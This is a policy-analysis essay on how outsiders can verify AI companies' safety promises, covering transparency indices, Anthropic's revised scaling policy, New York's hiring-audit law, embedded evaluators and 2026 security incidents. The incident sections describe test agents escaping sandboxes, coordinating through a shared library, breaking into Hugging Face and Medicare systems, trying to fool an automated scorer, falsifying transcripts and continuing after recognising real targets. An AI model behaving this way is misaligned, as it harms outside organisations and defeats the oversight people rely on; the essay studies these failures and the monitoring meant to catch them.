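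*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure, has the same weakness. It scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, although IBM scored 95 that year, the highest mark in the index's history. The researchers had designed new questions for 2025. They invited 23 companies, seven of which prepared reports, and wrote six more reports themselves. Some of the fall probably reflects greater secrecy, but harder questions or a different mix of companies could also have lowered the average. Comparing only the same companies on the same questions would be more informative.

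### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company can also change a promise before anyone sees whether it would have kept it. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

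In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which made any commitment to pause depend partly on the position of its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish detailed safety goals, which are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

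Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the old policy by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

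Critics objected that the old policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, regardless of what competitors did, and that a promise conditional on competitors was very different. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Both points are fair, but if a company can rewrite a promise before it has to act on it, outsiders never learn whether the company would have kept it.

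Anthropic had real reasons. The 2025 laboratory trial, which the company supported, gave an ambiguous result about models that were already out of date. However, Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that it would probably be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. The pledge to pause was most valuable if that help did not come. A policymaker can believe Anthropic's whole explanation and still put less weight on the next company's pledge.

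But she should be careful about which companies she marks down. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and in 2024 it admitted there that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it expanded the list of insiders the standard did not have to protect against. Outsiders know about the late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them. A rival with no recorded lapses may have kept its promises better, or it may not have checked for lapses.

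Not all revisions weaken a policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of Anthropic's investors, the power to approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports.

### When the law lets companies decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 seems to avoid these problems, because employers can't rewrite it. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

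The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices. The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does that. An employer has no audit to publish if it uses no such tool, or if it has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software merely advises the recruiter.

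The 18 audits would mean that 90% of covered employers complied if 20 of the 391 used tools that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

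The ratios can also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs, and even from different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. The ratio is 0.5 for women in the first job and 0.5 for men in the second. The merged data show 90 men and 90 women selected, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

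### Two inspections of the same companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases.

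Anyone relying on the department's figure would have thought that nearly every company obeyed the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the accuracy of the department's reviews and its handling of complaints. A newsletter from DiNapoli, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Inspectors are most needed in these cases. They can't rely on complaints, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

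The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If the department keeps that promise, the number of recorded violations will probably rise because it will have started looking for them properly, though a newspaper reader might conclude that employers are behaving worse.

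The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a short statement of why it is exempt. An employer that filed neither would then be breaking the law, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements.

Some of New York's difficulty would not arise with frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that a government can list them and visit each one, and SB 53 identifies them by revenue and computing power, which are easier to check than how far a recruiter relies on software. But a developer may still decide whether a safeguard applies to a given model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A missing safeguard can therefore be either a breach or an exemption, as a missing audit can in New York.

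In another respect, frontier AI is harder to audit. Hiring tools make thousands of decisions a year, so an auditor who has the data can easily calculate whether a tool favours men. There is no comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety procedures, but not whether those procedures prevented a disaster.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Outside auditors are the usual remedy when a company's own claims can't be trusted, but whether they help depends a good deal on who hires them. The most direct evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution measured by private auditors whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that moved a random half of a group of these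 factories to a different system. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Catching a dishonest auditor was also easier in Gujarat than it would be at an AI company, because a second engineer could measure the smoke again.

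The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Crowell & Moring describe the accord as a single page, and Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards, so they will help decide what their own audits involve.

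Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identified a "giant loophole" in the accord, asking who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The question is still reasonable for a profession with no agreed standards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic made the pledge first, in September 2026, and Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Much depends on the terms, which differ considerably:

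| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions that it may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
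| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests of their behaviour, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
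| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with office space and company computers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

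METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if it upsets Anthropic, it could lose that other business as well as its fee.

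OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November and said that their work would also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Many safety researchers thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages on Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

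OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety staff, so he had reason to be angry, but he also knew better than most critics what access its evaluators had.

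None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is a more serious gap for a policymaker who wants to know whether companies keep their promises. thezvi makes this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the programme and the choice of evaluators. The evaluators will study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests would catch bad behaviour. Both subjects are important, but an evaluator could report favourably on them while OpenAI broke a promise that nobody had asked the evaluator to check.

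One of Apollo's terms is better than anything in New York's law. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will know that something is missing.

### What the outside checks have produced

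The most substantial result by December 2026 came from a METR investigation that was separate from Anthropic's pledge and began before it. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times.

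This bears on a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 illustrated the threshold as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace achieved in one year. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside the policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She may be wrong, because METR mainly compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, not the policy's period, and an estimate that could be as low as 1.3 doesn't establish a doubling. But she could use evidence from inside the company to argue that a particular commitment now applied, which nobody could do for the White House commitments. Her view also deserves some extra weight because METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill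 for its access and so takes a risk by criticizing the company.

Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. It may have had sound commercial reasons, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted findings, where previously they had only Anthropic's judgement to rely on.

Little else was finished, though SecureBio had published a pilot review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report. OpenAI's evaluators had only just started, and Apollo's four months of work would run into 2027. Illinois's legally required audits begin in 2028, and SB 53 requires none.

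Better access also won't make the tests more accurate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and evaluators both say the science is far from able to ensure that models always behave as people intend. An evaluator can more easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on schedule, and acted on the results. Without any new science, the evaluator could publish a list of the company's commitments that a legislator could read in ten minutes, with each one marked as kept, broken, not yet due or impossible to check.

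Governments could also copy the Gujarat arrangement, with companies paying into a common fund and a third party assigning evaluators at random. But very few organisations can do these evaluations. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment would often send it back to a company it already depends on for access.

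## The security incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, outsiders relied mostly on tests and promises to judge how well AI companies contained their models. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents are the first large body of real-world feedback on containment, and some victims could give their own accounts. But most of the information came from the companies responsible, often weeks or months late.

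### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a task in many steps using software tools, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer that should have had no connection to the internet or to the other agents.

This isolation had been failing since May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software library, using it as a message board. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cyber test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the library crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They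 repaired it and cyber tests resumed two days later, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, and published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

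The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own inquiry. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention what the internal team saw in May, the June alert or the discovery of 5 July. A policymaker who read only this statement would have thought that OpenAI caught its agents about a week after the attack began. Five weeks later she would have learned that staff had been seeing warning signs for nearly two months.

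OpenAI was still investigating in July, so the omission doesn't prove that it was hiding anything. But Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies had described materially different ways into the systems. The August report showed that each had described part of the same attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI shortly before that report appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

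### What the two investigations could see

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff wrote the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
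|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own records, systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Warnings OpenAI missed | Describes several | Outside its scope |
| Quality of the safeguards and repairs | OpenAI judges its own | Outside its scope |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public |

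METR could therefore say almost nothing about OpenAI, but it could say a good deal about the agents, including that about 1,200 had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of why staff let the tests continue after 27 June, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask.

OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit for METR and supplied about 285 transcripts that its own staff had selected. When METR noted gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

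In July OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR later concluded that they had instead done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack would have gained them nothing. Trying to fool the scorer is more worrying than looking for an answer key, because people rely on scorers to find out what a model has done.

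METR had too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during editing, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent researchers.

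### Breaches the victims had missed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

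Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

The Australian case took longer to come out. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face breach, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays within the government too.

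Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach became public because Hugging Face caught an intruder and OpenAI then recognised its own agents. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, legislators might have entered the autumn believing that there had been few security incidents that year.

### Why reports can double

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reports of AI incidents doubled in a year, the cause could be more frequent failures, greater use, better detection, or people reporting more of what they detect. Road-safety officials can divide crashes by miles driven to get a rate, but for most uses of AI, nobody has a comparable measure of use. Santoro calls this the denominator problem.

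A simple formula separates the causes:

reported incidents = use × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

In the example below, "use" means the number of agent runs, and a "failure" is a run in which an agent breaks into a real system. The starting failure rate is close to the one Anthropic found, which was six in 141,006 runs, or about 43 per million. The other numbers are invented.

| Why reports doubled | Runs | Failures per million runs | Share detected | Share disclosed | Actual failures | Reports |
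|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 40 | 25% | 40% | 40 | 4 |
| Companies run more agents | 2 million | 40 | 25% | 40% | 80 | 8 |
| Agents fail more often | 1 million | 80 | 25% | 40% | 80 | 8 |
| Monitoring improves | 1 million | 40 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 8 |
| Companies disclose more | 1 million | 40 | 25% | 80% | 40 | 8 |

Break-ins double in two of these cases and do not increase in the other two. A successful policy can even raise the number of reported incidents. If a new law halved the failure rate but raised detection to 75% and disclosure to 80%, failures would fall from 40 to 20 while reports tripled from four to 12. The legislator who wrote the law would have to explain the increase.

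Different data would isolate each cause. Companies already have the number of runs in their logs and could publish it. To measure the share detected, they could stage some escapes without telling the monitoring team and count how many it catches. An inspector could measure the share disclosed by comparing a company's internal incident log with the incidents it has made public.

The failure rate is the hardest to measure. At 40 failures per million runs, a random sample of a thousand runs would contain none 96% of the time, so a small spot check would be useless. Measuring the rate requires searching nearly every run, as Anthropic did, and the measured rate is still too low if the search misses some failures.

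Which company had the worse record also depends on what is counted. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, because four of the runs hit the same organisation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents. Anthropic's record was worse by number of incidents, while OpenAI's was more than a hundred times worse by number of agents. The formula also treats failures as separate events, whereas OpenAI's agents recruited one another. Runs can be short or last for days, so a rate per hour of agent work might be fairer than a rate per run.

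The dates of incident reports can also be misleading. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry dated 1 September in an international incident monitor, but it concerns break-ins that took place between April and July. Plotting such entries by date would overstate the number of incidents in September.

### One set of events, several explanations

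Some people took the incidents as a sign that AI development was moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down in making their models more capable. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours.

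The three men sacrificed fairly little by making these statements, since an executive can ask the whole industry to slow down without offering to give up his place in it. Coxon sacrificed more, because he gave up his career. His resignation shows that he is sincere, but many sincere people have been wrong about AI in both directions.

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency attempt to regulate would make the United States lose the race to China. Johnson's argument doesn't depend on what happened at Hugging Face. He could accept everything in both reports and still think Chinese leadership in AI was the greater danger, so another similar report would be unlikely to persuade him.

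Other legislators took the danger seriously and distrusted the companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren called Nvidia an example of why technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. Companies and campaigners also distrusted one another's proposals. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry supervise itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

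Another explanation is that the tests were faulty. Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests had left one open, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. OpenAI's test had a different fault. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible, and the 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

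The faults mattered, but they don't explain everything. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, while others refused to join in. These agents faced the same test, so the test alone can't explain why they behaved differently.

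Incidents like these require both a flawed sandbox and a model that exploits the flaw. The companies would naturally prefer to talk about the sandbox, because it is easier to fix than the model. But ordinary workplaces are full of impossible tasks and misconfigured computers, so a model that behaves well only when everything is set up correctly will cause trouble outside the laboratory.

Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. The company is rightly cautious about this result, since its evidence is a single run and it didn't design the three incidents as a comparison. A proper experiment would give each model the same tasks in a sealed copy of the internet, some solvable and some not, with and without clear instructions about what was off limits. If the break-ins disappeared whenever the tasks were solvable and the instructions clear, the people who blame the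 tests would be largely right. The experiment would also require the models to believe the copy was the real internet, and the better ones may not.

### Does a warning shot settle the argument?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot", a term people in AI safety use for an accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. Many of them had expected a warning shot to end the dispute over whether the danger was real.

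Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued against this hope in a 2022 essay, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. He pointed out that COVID had killed millions of people and governments still had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. If a disaster of that size did not lead to such an obvious precaution, he argued, an AI accident would probably not lead to good AI policy, which is harder to design.

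Events since July partly support his view. When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members left to campaign. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI. A bipartisan bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. None of the proposals came close to becoming law before the break. At the end of the month, Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord.

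On 5 October the New York City Council heard testimony on AI risk from people at AI companies and people who had recently left them, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. A city council has little power over how companies train their models, so the hearing is better evidence of how far the worry had spread than of what anyone was about to do.

Democrats won back Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the proposals circulating by 4 December, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Legislators had not agreed on which of these ideas to enact, or on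 whether federal law should override state laws.

The absence of a law by December is only weak evidence for Soares's view. Suppose that, if Congress were eventually going to act, it had a one-in-twenty chance of finishing within five months, with an election in the middle. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that Congress would act should now be 49% confident. The Hugging Face breach also killed nobody, so it was a much smaller shock than the pandemic in Soares's comparison.

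The incidents' effect on public opinion is hard to judge for a different reason. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Many Americans would therefore agree with a legislator who wants to slow it down, but the poll doesn't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters didn't ask the same question before July.

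The breach also did not settle the most useful question from the forecasters' adversarial collaboration, which was whether leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents did acquire resources, by taking over servers and collecting passwords. A sceptic can say that people stayed in control, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it decided to. A worried forecaster can answer that OpenAI took almost two months to stop them.

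Opinion seems to have moved most on a smaller measure, the compulsory reporting of breaches. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support it, and it is among the leading proposals in Congress. People who think the danger is rogue AI and people who think it is careless engineering can both want prompt reports of break-ins. They would still disagree about whether to halt development, as the new campaign group Irreplaceable demands. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged.

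### Pauses, new controls and the evidence for them

After the breach, OpenAI paused a type of training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic's response also included a temporary halt in training, according to the OECD.

A pause prevents accidents only in the work it stops. Two weeks without an accident during a pause are therefore no evidence of what will happen when training resumes. The value of the pause depends on what the company fixes before then.

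OpenAI's main fix is a monitoring system in which AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with software tools. It tried the system on records of the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

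That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they should be expected to detect it. Detecting an incident the designers haven't seen is a harder test. The system also depends on agents writing down their intentions. In July they did so very openly, even when they were planning to deceive the scorer, but Purser warns that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

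More alerts would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The company has therefore added a rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule is technically simpler than the monitors, but it deals more directly with what went wrong. If the June alert had counted as one of the most severe, the rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

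OpenAI also reports that its models can become over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same cyber test when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This supports the people who blame the test conditions. It is less reassuring for a company that runs many agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. If one run in a hundred led to an attack, 50,000 runs would produce 500 attacks, and a hundredfold improvement would still leave five.

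Some of the behaviour began in training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their training environments, which taught them to do it again. It is now building training tasks that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping. To show that this works, it could give the retrained models impossible tasks of a kind not used in training and publish how often they stopped.

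OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may well find more old breaches. A legislator should ask for incidents sorted by the date they happened, so that old breaches don't count against controls introduced later.

She should also ask the companies to let an outside evaluator stage escapes without warning, and to publish how many the monitors caught and how long it took someone to stop the run. Fewer break-ins per million hours of agent work would then be fairly good evidence that the controls were working, as long as the monitors caught at least as many staged escapes as before.
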